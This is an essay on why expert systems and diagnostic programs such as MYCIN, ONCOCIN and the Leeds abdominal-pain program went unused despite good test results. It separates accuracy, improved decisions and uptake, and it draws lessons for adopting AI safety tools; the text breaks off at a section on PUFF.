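# Why validated AI systems go unused, and what this means for the adoption of AI safety tools

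## Expert systems and the record of their abandonment

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge from human specialists, usually in the form of if-then rules. Universities and companies built many of them in the 1970s and 1980s, and in tests some matched or outperformed the specialists they imitated. But when a researcher followed up on a group of commercial expert systems in the early 1990s, most were no longer in use. Computing researchers have long asked why programs that work go unused. The question now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) safety, because people who build safety tools (techniques or products that prevent or reveal harm from an AI system) also have to get somebody to use them.

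### How the programs worked, and what people expected

An expert system keeps its rules in a knowledge base, separate from the inference program (or inference engine) that applies them to a case, so a builder can in principle correct a rule without rewriting the program. The user supplies the facts of the case and reads the advice. O'Keefe and Preece, in *The Development, Validation and Implementation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, give a rule from factory scheduling: if the workload at work cell 14 exceeds a set threshold, send no more work to that cell. An inference program can run forwards from the facts, adding each conclusion to them and going through the rules again. It can also run backwards from a possible conclusion, finding the rules that would establish it and asking the user for any missing facts.

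This design was a response to the limits of earlier AI programs, which searched through possible solutions. On real problems, the possibilities multiplied faster than any computer could check them. The US National Bureau of Standards (1982) reported that knowledge of the field often mattered more than the search strategy, and that expert systems were starting to move from university laboratories into commercial use. Famous examples included MYCIN, which advised on infections, and XCON, which worked out the parts needed for minicomputer orders.

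Expectations for expert systems were high. In May 1983 Frederick Hayes-Roth of Teknowledge, which sold them, told a business workshop that they equalled or exceeded human experts at complex tasks. Gaines (2000) quotes the claim in *Knowledge Science and Technology* and remembers the 1985 international AI conference in Los Angeles as something like a rock concert, with more than 7,500 people attending and thousands of them trying to get into rooms that seated 500 or fewer. A 1985 market projection put AI sales at $719 million that year and over $4.2 billion in 1990, although expert systems proper made up only $810 million of the 1990 figure.

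Some observers were less enthusiastic. Chang and two colleagues at the British consultancy Butler Cox called the technique primitive and predicted that it would not revolutionise data processing within five years (Chang, 1983). But four years later, the first chapter of Butler Cox (1987) presented expert systems as "an opportunity for business now".

### What a test can show

People who call a system a success may mean that it is accurate, that it improves decisions, or that it has high uptake. Each claim needs its own evidence. A system is accurate if, given the facts of a case, it reaches the answer that specialists reach or the one that later proves right. It improves decisions if people who have its advice choose better than people who do not. Uptake is the share of suitable cases in which people use the system, which is different from whether their employer has bought or installed it.

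An accurate program does not necessarily improve decisions or get used. A program that agrees with specialists on 95 of 100 old cases improves nothing if its users would have got those 95 right anyway. And a program that improves decisions in an experiment, where participants have to read its advice, may go unused in an office where nobody has to.

Developers mostly tested for accuracy. O'Keefe and Preece, reviewing practice in the mid-1990s, found that by far the most common method was to run cases that experts had already solved and compare the answers. A program that passes is validated in the basic sense that somebody has measured its performance against a stated standard, here the judgement of specialists. The method is convenient, but old cases may not resemble later ones, and experts often contradict one another, which makes their judgement an inconsistent standard. A pass also covers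 only the task tested. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, had already suggested asking what level of expertise a program shows, and over what range of set tasks, instead of whether it is "expert".

O'Keefe and Preece distinguish how well the software performs alone from how well it performs when real users do the real task with it. Where use is optional, they advise developers to set criteria for usage early, even before anyone knows how to measure it. In their experience, however, few developers began a project with any idea of how they would validate the result. Most validation methods require a nearly finished program, so testing came late, when the budget was under strain.

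### What happened to the systems

In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) used a telephone survey to trace an important subset of the systems listed in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. Companies had built these systems in the early and mid-1980s. Between 1987 and 1992, most of them fell into disuse or their owners abandoned them, while about a third continued to thrive.

Gill's explanation has been as influential as the count. Gill concluded that the systems were short-lived mainly for managerial reasons, not because they failed to meet technical or economic objectives. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities shifted. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) adds in its summary of the study that the systems had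 an initial reputation for success, and that Gill also drew attention to their legal implications.

A telephone survey is more reliable for finding out whether a program is still running than why it was abandoned. Respondents are recalling decisions that may be several years old, and developers have a motive to blame management rather than the software. Where the developers had left, which Gill describes as a common problem, someone else had to reconstruct the reasons. The figure of a third still in use is probably too high, since a system that nobody can locate is more likely to have been abandoned than to be still running.

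The catalogue itself listed only a selection of applications. Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, who charted the industry up to 1990, thought there were already far too many for anyone to keep track of. Being listed also did not mean that a system had been validated. Gill notes that many well-publicised applications turned out to be "pure hype", so the survey is evidence about systems with good reputations, perhaps only some of which were earned in careful tests.

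Managerial and technical causes are also hard to separate, as the move from development to maintenance shows. Nurminen and colleagues worked on eight expert systems that Nokia's research centre developed between 1986 and 1990. One of them, RFT, helped engineers design radio circuits and was meant partly to collect experienced staff's design rules for novices to use. The prototype was relatively easy to build, but the rules were harder to keep up to date, and only RFT's graphical interface survived. A manager could record this as a failure to provide for maintenance, while an engineer might call it a property of large rule sets. O'Keefe and Preece write that expert systems "rarely fail due to technical problems", yet by their own account, small systems that fail early do so because of unresolved technical or functional problems, such as a bad interface or an inability to handle variations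 in the task.

Some of the systems that went out of use had hardly failed. Nokia's DXCON was slow, with some operations taking half an hour, but it configured several hundred deliveries of telephone exchange equipment. It went out of use around 1997 because the fixed-line exchange business had declined. A survey like Gill's would count it as disused. Nokia Planner, a project management tool, became a commercial product, but its users mostly ignored the automatic scheduling and moved the tasks around by hand, so the program survived but was largely no longer used as an expert system. Nurminen and colleagues chose systems that they had helped to build and thought successful, so their cases can't show how often expert systems last. They do show that asking only whether a system survived misses why it went out of use and whether people still used its expert-system features.

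### Counting launches and counting survivors

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* gives a much more positive picture. It surveys publications and records 440 expert systems in use. Many had cut the time for a task from days to hours, minutes or seconds, and the survey concludes that expert systems had become indispensable to effective management. Ninety-seven per cent of the papers date from 1986 or later.

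Both findings can be true. A survey of publications counts a system when somebody writes about it, and cannot remove it when people stop using it. Nurminen and colleagues complain that published descriptions usually concern prototypes or systems that have been in use for only a short time. People also have little reason to write a paper about a program that their colleagues ignored. The 440 is therefore closer to the number of systems launched over fourteen years than to the number in use on any one date. If Gill's proportion held for these systems, roughly 150 of them would have been thriving five years on, but the two samples are different enough that it might not hold.

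The tally also lacks a denominator, because it leaves out every system that nobody described in print. Buchanan (1986), in *Expert systems*, listed about sixty systems in field tests or routine use. Trade reporting was no more reliable. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?*, a newsletter review of the 1989 market, relied on reports from vendors and selected customers, a method it called "less than scientific". *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations at large, was far less encouraging than the count of 440. It found very little use of the technology, and much of that use was in routine roles.

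The measure of success matters as much as the choice of cases. *Exploring the Factors Associated with Expert-Systems Success* (Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal, 1995), published in the same journal issue as Gill's survey, started from the premise that companies increasingly depended on expert systems. It studied systems at IBM and measured success by user satisfaction, so a system that had lost all its users could not score badly.

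The systems that lasted seldom matched the original picture of a professional consulting a machine. O'Keefe and Preece cite loan approval, where a program settles routine applications and passes the rest to a person, and product configuration. They judged that decision support, in which software advises a person who makes the final decision, had not been a successful area. When a program imposed its own order on a decision, users looked for ways around it. Gaines describes a lasting success at the drug company Eli Lilly, where an expert system took over monitoring fermentation tanks from a specialist called Phil. It saved him 40 hours a month and paged him or an assistant when it found a problem or its conclusion was uncertain.

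Other systems stayed in use but were no longer called expert systems. Database products included rule processing as an ordinary feature, and vendors stopped using the term "expert system" in their marketing. Gaines calls this the Michie effect, after the AI pioneer Donald Michie: once people understand how a technique works, they stop regarding it as intelligence and treat it as normal computing. Any count of "expert systems" from the 1990s will miss such cases. This does little to weaken Gill's finding, though, because Gill tracked particular programs rather than the label.

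### The comparison with language models

*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) compares the expert systems boom with the current one in large language models. It lists technical limits first among the reasons the earlier boom ended. Expert systems were brittle, meaning unreliable at or beyond the edge of their knowledge. They lacked common sense, could not learn, and were expensive to build and maintain. They also tended to address only a small part of a professional's job. A program that solved medical diagnosis, for example, did little for doctors, who spend little of their time on diagnosis. Four leading firms, none of which exists today, sold "shells", which were expert systems without the knowledge. But acquiring the knowledge was the main expense, and customers wanted it included.

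Senator and Gill explain different events, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Gill asked why companies stopped running systems they already had, while Senator mostly asked why sponsors and investors stopped paying for new ones. Brittleness could have deterred new buyers without causing companies to abandon programs that were already doing their narrow jobs.

Senator treats language models as another way of capturing knowledge. Engineers wrote the rules of expert systems by hand, whereas language models learn from the internet. Their knowledge is therefore far more extensive, but it is uncurated and stored as numerical weights that people can hardly inspect. Both booms needed special hardware. The Lisp workstations of the 1980s sold in small numbers, mainly to research laboratories, and lost out to cheaper general-purpose machines, while today's chips come from some of the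 richest companies in the world. Investment in expert systems was around $1 billion in 1985, compared with more than $252 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2024. At the main American AI conference, the number of papers with language models in the title rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025.

Senator describes three ways a technology boom can end. In disillusionment, the technology falls short of inflated hopes and loses its funding. In realism, it becomes one component among others. In explosion, it meets or exceeds the hopes and transforms the world, as the internet did. The expert systems boom ended in disillusionment. Senator hopes the language model boom will end in realism and does not rule out explosion.

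This forecast rests on few precedents, and paper titles and investment totals measure enthusiasm rather than use. Two of Senator's other figures are more relevant: 78% of organisations use AI for at least one function, and 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI are failing. The first, much like the count of 440 systems, includes everyone who has started, while the second, like Gill's third, measures how the attempts turned out. Both figures date from 2025 or earlier, which is a long time ago in this field.

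Gill's four managerial factors themselves need explaining. "Lack of acceptance by users" describes an outcome, and a company that lets a working program lapse usually has a reason. Gill (1996), in *Expert Systems Usage*, examined a set of systems from the same period and found that long-term use was related to how a system had changed its user's task, such as whether it gave them more control or less routine work. Poor fit with daily work is one possible cause. Another is that the accuracy measured in a test did not carry over to ordinary practice. Users may also have distrusted the advice or never noticed its benefits, and they or their employers may have feared the legal consequences of following or ignoring it. Keeping the knowledge correct as the world changed may have cost more than planned, and sometimes the people who had to pay were not the ones who stood to benefit.

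## Whether good test results held in ordinary hospitals

The simplest explanation for an unused system is that it was worse than its trials suggested, and doctors were sensible to ignore its bad advice. Around 1970, Tim de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds developed a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that is a good case for testing this explanation. Unlike MYCIN, which never entered routine medical use, the Leeds program went into many hospitals, and researchers measured its accuracy and its use over about twenty years. It was a statistical decision support system rather than an expert system, because it used frequencies counted in patient records instead of rules taken from specialists.

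### How the program reached a diagnosis

Abdominal pain counts as acute if it began within the past week. About half the patients who come to hospital with it have non-specific pain, which has no identifiable serious cause and usually goes away. Around a quarter have appendicitis, which normally needs surgery. Surgeons who operate too readily will remove healthy appendixes, but waiting too long risks letting an inflamed one burst.

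To use the program, a doctor recorded the patient's history and examination on a printed form, and the doctor or an assistant typed the findings into the computer. The program then worked out the probability of each of seven conditions using Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For a condition D and findings f₁ to fₙ, the calculation was:

P(D | f₁, …, fₙ) = P(D) × P(f₁ | D) × … × P(fₙ | D) ÷ S

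Here P(D) is how common the condition was among earlier patients, and P(f₁ | D) is how often patients with that condition had the first finding. S is the sum of the same product over all the conditions, which makes the probabilities add up to 100%.

A small example, with invented numbers and only two conditions, shows how this works. Suppose 30% of patients have appendicitis and 70% have non-specific pain. A new patient's pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen, which happens in 60% of appendicitis cases and 15% of non-specific ones. The products are 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 and 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.105, so the probability of appendicitis rises from 30% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.105), or 63%. The patient also tenses the abdominal muscles when touched. This sign, called guarding, occurs in 50% of appendicitis cases and 10% of the others. Multiplying by these rates gives 0.09 and 0.0105, and the probability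 rises to 90%.

The second step assumes that the two findings occur independently within each condition. But if, among patients whose pain has moved, guarding is just as common in non-specific pain as in appendicitis, then guarding adds no information. The right answer is still 63%, but the program would report 90%. Statisticians call the method "naive" or "idiot's" Bayes because of this double counting, as Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) explain in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, a review for Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

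*Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a 1999 commentary by Hasman, describes how the Leeds team checked whether different doctors recorded the same finding in the same way, and dropped the findings on which they differed. The team also tried replacing the frequencies counted from cases with doctors' own estimates, which would have saved the work of collecting thousands of cases, but the program did significantly worse with the estimates.

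### Results at Leeds

In 1971 the team tested the program on 304 emergency patients in one surgical unit at the General Infirmary in Leeds. Its most probable diagnosis matched the final one in 279 cases, or 91.8%. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242 cases, or 79.6%. The program identified 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis. It mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis in six patients, while the senior doctors did so in 27.

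This test was more demanding than the usual method for expert systems, which is to run old cases through the program. The patients were new, and the treating doctors did not see the program's answer. The team counted ten cases as failures because the patient's condition was not on the program's list or the doctors could not agree on what to enter. Senior doctors also had an advantage over the program, since they often saw the patient hours after it received its data, when the signs were clearer. But all the patients came from one unit in the hospital where the team worked.

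In 1974, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported a longer series of 552 patients, in which the program's accuracy was almost the same (91.5%, against 81.2% for the senior doctor). The doctors also improved markedly during the trial. The share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then rose back towards its earlier level after the trial closed in August 1972. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that doctors had benefited from constant feedback and from the discipline of preparing data for a computer. If so, some of the benefit came from taking part in the trial rather than from the program's advice.

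### The eight-centre trial

The largest trial tested whether doctors in ordinary hospitals did better with the program. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) covered eight British centres, more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. De Dombal was a co-author, and the Leeds group analysed the data. The main measure was how often the first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, made the correct diagnosis. This rose from 45.6% before the system arrived to 65.3% afterwards, and the share of appendices that had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference that could easily be chance.

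A newspaper report of July 1986, *Computer has answers to stomach aches*, said that computers were far better than most doctors at diagnosing severe abdominal pain, and that using them throughout the NHS could save £23 million a year. But the program's own accuracy in this trial was only 68.2%, far below the 91.8% at Leeds. The 68.2% excludes patients whose diagnosis seemed obvious to the doctor, and including them raises it to just over 70%. Many of the new patients were also seen first by inexperienced doctors, and the program had to work from their findings.

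The trial used a before-and-after design, comparing 4,075 patients from a baseline period with 12,662 from the period when the system was available, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected the result. The trial also counted a blank diagnosis as an error, and the share of blanks fell from 14% to 2%. A doctor who started writing down a best guess would have scored higher without becoming better at diagnosis.

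In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each part of the package. They divided 112 doctors into groups. All the groups used the structured forms, but some also had computers, some received regular feedback on their performance, and some had both. Initial accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with forms alone, to 64.8% with forms and computers, and to at least 68% at every hospital with forms, computers and feedback. Forms without the program thus account for 11 of the 19 points gained by doctors who had forms and computers.

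A form can help by reminding a tired or distracted doctor to ask about something they might have missed, and by making them commit to a diagnosis. However, since every group had forms, the 11 points come from a comparison with the baseline period. Some of the 11 points could come from doctors taking more care because they knew researchers were watching, although Adams and colleagues argue that a staggered design corrected for this.

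Friedman and Wyatt, in a reanalysis cited by Liu and colleagues, gave the program even less credit. They attributed 14 percentage points of the improvement six months after the system's introduction to the forms, 13 to feedback and only one to the computer's advice. Liu and colleagues object that the centres used different protocols, so they regard the trial as eight separate studies whose results should not have been pooled. The exact split is therefore uncertain, but the forms contributed more than the program in both analyses.

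### A randomised test of the package

A later trial at Whipps Cross Hospital in London, published by Wellwood and colleagues in 1992, dealt with some of these problems by assigning doctors to groups at random. Liu and colleagues, whose team included Wellwood, found it the only study of effects on patients rigorous enough for their review. Forty doctors saw 5,193 patients. One group had no aid, and the others had forms alone, forms and the program's output, or forms, output and monthly feedback meetings.

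| What the doctors had | Patients admitted to hospital |
|---|---|
| No aid | 42.8% |
| Forms | 38.2% |
| Forms and program | 38.5% |
| Forms, program and feedback | 34.2% |

Fewer admissions are good only if the people sent home don't need surgery, and the trial found no sign that they did. Rates of burst appendix and unnecessary surgery did not differ significantly between the groups. Adding the program to the forms made no difference to admissions.

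This does not prove that the program was useless, for two reasons. Doctors with access to it used it in only half of the eligible cases, and had its output before making their diagnosis in only 39%. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering the program, which is what a hospital manager needs to know, but it probably understates the effect of reading the advice. Burst appendices were also too rare for a precise comparison. A 2017 review, *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules*, reports that the rate of burst appendices with the program was 0.81 times the rate with forms alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 2.16. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a large benefit to a doubling of the risk.

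Liu and colleagues conclude that a paper checklist is probably 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer. This ratio overstates paper's advantage, because it compares the price of one sheet, which serves one patient, with that of a handheld computer that could serve hundreds. Even so, a hospital that adopted the forms without the program would have kept much of the measured benefit at very little cost.

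### Accuracy away from Leeds

Sutton's *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989) reports the most damaging results, from a test of a program called CAD-A on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. CAD-A was right in 48% to 59% of cases and an amended version in 56% to 62%, while the hospitals' own doctors were right in 65%. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had "no useful role" in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. Liu and colleagues class CAD-A as a separate system from the Leeds program, so the result is stronger evidence about the Bayesian method than about the Leeds software.

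The Leeds program also performed worse outside Leeds. At Whipps Cross it identified 82 of 130 patients with appendicitis (63%), compared with 84 of 85 at Leeds. Doctors who made their own diagnoses of the same 130 patients identified 103. The program was slightly better than the doctors at recognising patients who did not have appendicitis (94.7% against 92.0%), but missing a case is usually more dangerous than wrongly diagnosing one.

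Liu and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of diagnostic aids for abdominal pain, including scoring systems and neural networks. They compared results using the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in a patient with the disease divided by the odds in a patient without it. The ratio was about eight times higher when researchers tested an aid on new patients at the centre where it was developed than when they tested it at another centre. It was about three times higher when developers tested their own aid than when independent researchers did. The review could examine only one factor at a time, and developers often test at their own centre, so these two effects probably overlap and should not be multiplied.

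Four studies, including Sutton's and the Whipps Cross trial, met the stricter condition of an independent test at a different centre. Their combined results showed no clear difference between the aids and unaided doctors in missed cases or false alarms, and the large advantage that the Leeds team had measured did not appear. The individual results varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

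Bayes' theorem helps explain why. In the 1971 trial, 28% of the patients had appendicitis, and all had already been admitted to a surgical unit. At Whipps Cross, where doctors were seeing patients in the emergency department, only 6% had it. In the invented example above, a patient with both findings had a 90% chance of appendicitis. If only 6% of patients had the disease, the same findings would give a 56% chance, but a program still using the old frequency would report 90%. Hasman likewise points out that hospitals receive different mixes of patients depending on who refers them.

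Hasman also notes that doctors in different places gave the same terms different meanings. Suppose doctors at a new hospital call milder tension "guarding", so they record guarding in 30% of patients with non-specific pain instead of 10%. The correct probability in the example drops from 90% to 74%, but the program's answer again stays the same. Hasman warns that using the system in such conditions could be dangerous, and says that moving it to a new hospital required a lot of extra work, including training the doctors. The Leeds team had agreed on its definitions with its own colleagues, so a test at Leeds could not reveal this problem.

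Hospitals could have recovered some of the lost accuracy by counting their own cases and agreeing on their own definitions, but collecting local data takes staff and time. By 1986 the program was using records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries, though a larger and more varied collection does not necessarily resemble the patients at any particular hospital.

### Which hospitals kept using it

Use of these systems seems to have depended on more than their accuracy. In the eight-centre trial, Adams and colleagues report that doctors obtained the computer's advice in 75.1% of possible cases, although their counts come to 74.1%. This is high uptake for an optional system, but doctors ran the program themselves in only 44.5% of cases, and a research assistant ran it in another 29.6%. Much of the recorded uptake therefore depended on a research assistant, whom an ordinary hospital might not employ.

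The doctors mostly liked the system. In a survey after the trial, 94.3% of those who gave a view thought it should be more widely available, though 30.3% of the 76 respondents said it took too much time when they were busy. Even so, use fell sharply at one of the eight hospitals. According to a separate report that Liu and colleagues cite, doctors there used the system in 64% of cases at first, then lost interest until the figure was 10%. Adams and colleagues had found similar improvements in diagnosis across the hospitals, so unusually poor results at this one are unlikely to explain the decline.

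Seven health districts in the North Western Region of England introduced the program on a trial basis in 1987, encouraged by good reports from elsewhere but without the full support of a research project. After 12 months, only two still used it in routine patient care. For *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993), Clyma and Lancaster interviewed people involved in the trial, including each district's chief executive, the consultant responsible for the system and clerical staff. They identified three main obstacles: consultants did not support the system, junior doctors viewed it negatively, and there was too little clerical help.

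Inaccuracy is not on that list, but it may have contributed to the junior doctors' negative attitude. Those who had seen the program make obvious mistakes would have had good reason for such an attitude, and interviews about implementation are a weak way to detect this. The shortage of clerical help is easier to interpret. In the eight-centre trial, an assistant had run the program for almost a third of the patients. Without an assistant, doctors did the typing or it did not get done.

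Airedale, a district hospital in Yorkshire and an early user of the program, had the opposite experience. In 1990 its surgical team published an account of twelve years' use, reporting that the benefits had lasted. The team had chosen the system and kept it going, so its account is weaker evidence about accuracy than an independent trial would be, but it is good evidence that a busy general hospital could keep using the program for much longer than a research project lasts. Airedale and the North Western districts had essentially the same software, so the difference in how long they used it was probably due in large part to the hospitals themselves.

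Sutton wrote in a January 1989 review, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, that the technique had seemed very promising fifteen years earlier but was now little used. Sutton thought the program was less accurate than doctors, but accepted that patients had done better in hospitals that introduced it. The review recommended concentrating on the forms and the feedback. Giving up the program may therefore have been a reasonable decision for many hospitals, rather than a failure to recognise a good tool.

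### What "validated" could mean

A 1972 trial validated the Leeds program against final diagnoses for emergency patients in one surgical unit, and later results do not show that the trial was wrong. The 1986 trial provided evidence that junior doctors diagnosed better after their hospital introduced a package of forms, computers and feedback. Other hospitals still needed to know whether the program would improve on their own doctors' judgement of their own patients, and by more than a printed form would.

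Answering the first part requires external validation, which means testing the system at places and on cases that its developers did not use to build it. External validation is still a problem for medical software, as hospitals later found with the Epic sepsis model, which warns of life-threatening reactions to infection. Answering the second requires a comparison with the cheapest available alternative, which for the Leeds program was a sheet of paper. A system can pass a fair test against specialists without having been checked in either way, and an adopter who hears only that it is "validated" cannot tell whether these checks were done.

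## Fit with daily work

Doctors never used MYCIN, a program that a Stanford University team built in the 1970s to advise on infections, although outside specialists in a blinded test rated its prescriptions at least as highly as those of Stanford's own experts. Its designers later attributed the lack of use largely to the amount of work each consultation gave the doctor.

### How one goal led to fifty questions

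MYCIN recommended antibiotics for patients with serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism responsible. It eventually had about 500 rules. Van Melle (1978), in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives a typical one, here in slightly plainer English:

*If the organism is gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it is anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is bacteroides.*

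Gram-negative bacteria do not hold a particular laboratory stain, and anaerobic bacteria grow without oxygen. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) for how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. If the doctor was unsure of some of the facts, MYCIN weakened the conclusion based on the least certain of the three conditions.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, so it could ask about details that seemed remote from the patient. In one consultation that van Melle reproduces, it asked whether anyone had added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. The goal was to decide which organisms needed treatment. One rule for this depended on whether the organism was causing significant disease. A second rule made that depend on whether the organism was just a contaminant in the sample, and a third made that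 depend on the penicillinase. No rule could supply this fact, so the program asked the doctor. The doctor could see the three rules one after another by typing WHY three times.

Each goal also brought in many rules. According to lecture slides from MIT, MYCIN set general goals, such as determining an organism's identity, instead of checking only whether it was *E. coli*, and then tried every relevant rule. It did skip rules that known facts had already ruled out, and it didn't ask for anything it could deduce with certainty. Even so, a consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions, and *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that the number grew as the designers added knowledge.

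In a sample consultation about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood, the program first asked for his name, sex and age. It then asked for the site, date and time of the culture, and didn't ask whether he had a fever until question 26. At the end it listed four likely organisms and recommended a single drug to cover all of them, with a dose based on his weight.

The doctor could not start by telling MYCIN the crucial fact, but had to wait for the program to ask about it. The designers chose this arrangement because a program that accepted free descriptions would have had to understand ordinary English, which was then extremely difficult. If the program asked the questions, it needed to understand only answers of a word or two. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the designers admit that this was not the best choice for users, and find that ironic because they had meant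 to spare doctors the annoyance of being misunderstood. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher, wrote an addition called BAOBAB that accepted a description of the patient at the start, but it never worked well enough to include in MYCIN.

### The blinded evaluation

*The Problem of Evaluation* describes two earlier evaluations of MYCIN on patients with bacteria in the blood. In each, specialists reviewed its advice on 15 patients and approved about 75% of it, short of the 90% the team had wanted. But the reviewers knew that the advice came from a computer, and some of their comments suggested that they held this against it. Also, no one knew how much of a human specialist's advice they would have approved.

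*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records. The researchers ran MYCIN on a written summary of each case and gave the same summaries to five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student. They also included the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved.

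| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better | Cases (of 10) where most specialists accepted the treatment | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Stanford faculty (average of five) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

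MYCIN ranked first with 52 favourable ratings out of 80, and the best faculty member received 50. The ratings of the ten prescribers differed by more than chance would explain, but the student's poor score contributed to that difference, so the test does not establish that MYCIN was better than the faculty. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation, but they kept it small because each specialist already had to work through ten complex cases and 100 prescriptions.

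Any two of the specialists agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that, in a later analysis of the same data, fellow judges approved the specialists' own treatments about 70% of the time, and half of the specialists scored higher than any of the ten prescribers, including MYCIN. The safest conclusion is that MYCIN was about as good as Stanford's experts on hard cases. It also prescribed drugs sparingly. The doctors who treated the patients covered every treatable organism too, but in eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

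The test did not require the specialists to answer MYCIN's questions, which would be the most troublesome part of using it. The researchers supplied the answers from prepared summaries, and the specialists judged only the resulting advice. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had not studied whether practising doctors would accept the program, and they list its effect on patients, its cost and its legal implications as other open questions.

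### Why the designers kept it off the wards

The team had meant to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and by late 1978 it had stopped developing the program. Some of the reasons had nothing to do with users. MYCIN needed to cover more kinds of infection, but Axline and Yu, two of the infectious disease experts who could have supplied the knowledge, were leaving Stanford. Money was also short. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, agencies interested in patient care wanted a finished product, while others would not pay for medical and AI research together. After the first three years, only the AI research received funding. The designers had also lost enthusiasm because they had found weaknesses in MYCIN's design and preferred to fix them in a new system.

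*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* says the team could have ignored all of this, since the program worked and a clinical test would have taken little extra effort. Their belief that doctors would reject the program dissuaded them. The team had evidence that doctors often chose the wrong antibiotics, but most doctors seemed satisfied with their own choices and unlikely to seek advice.

Asking for advice also took a lot of work, and doctors would rather phone a specialist. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. The team considered connecting the machines but lacked the resources, and a shared research computer could not have given doctors reliable service anyway. When the computer was busy, it paused between questions, and a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.

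This was a prediction, because MYCIN was never tried on a ward where doctors could reject it. Designers who already wanted to move on also had a motive to believe it. Other obstacles might have been enough to prevent adoption, because the computers that could run MYCIN were expensive and it covered too few infections to justify the cost. But the prediction contradicted the designers' earlier belief that if they built an excellent program for an important problem, other people would see to its adoption. They came to regard that belief as naive. Two later programs partly test their explanation, because both drew on MYCIN's methods but required much less of the user.

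### ONCOCIN and the flow sheet

ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy for patients in trials of cancer treatments. Each trial has a protocol that sets out the drugs, the doses and how to adjust them. Doctors in Stanford's oncology clinic already recorded every visit on a paper form called a flow sheet, and the designers made the program replace this form. They began in July 1979 by studying how information moved around the clinic, then showed mock-ups to people with little computer experience and revised them until everybody was satisfied.

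After examining a patient, the doctor went to a terminal and filled in an on-screen copy of the flow sheet. A special keypad had labels such as "Next Blank" instead of the programmers' term "Next Field". Doctors could enter facts in any order and leave most fields blank, but they had to enter two blood counts and any recent radiation therapy. A separate program worked out the treatment as the doctor entered the data, so its recommendation was usually ready when the form was complete. The doctor could accept or change it. The whole process took 5 to 7 minutes, and doctors learned to use the system in half an hour.

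The system entered the clinic in May 1981, and doctors soon found faults in it. It interrupted them with questions about information that was not on the flow sheet, so the designers moved those questions later in the form and made them optional. It also required a reason for even minor dose changes, such as one that allowed a more convenient pill size. The project's oncologists then set a range for each drug within which doctors could change the dose without explanation. When doctors asked for a printed progress note, the designers added one, and the system immediately became more attractive because doctors no longer had to dictate the note.

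The printed note clearly saved doctors time, but the 5 to 7 minutes at the terminal did so only if the paper form had taken longer. ONCOCIN also had a data manager on hand whenever it was running, to train doctors and keep the records up to date. The designers call this role "particularly crucial", and the Leeds program for abdominal pain had similarly relied on research assistants. ONCOCIN covered only a few protocols, and at first it ran just three mornings a week, so the records of patients who came at other times fell behind.

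The designers expected ONCOCIN to become a full part of the clinic within a few years. Stanford University's *Annual Report-Year 15* (1988) describes slower progress. The first version was available in the clinic from 1981 to 1985. In mid-1986 the team installed a complete rewrite that ran on workstations, but it had no stable release until early 1988, when the team was still training doctors to use it. ONCOCIN was therefore in the clinic for about seven years, with a gap in the middle, but a federal research grant was paying for its development and its own developers were on hand to maintain it. One suggestion from the clinic was that the new version should be useful for managing data even before the team had entered the full treatment protocol, so some of the system's value evidently lay in record-keeping rather than advice.

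### PUFF and the lung report

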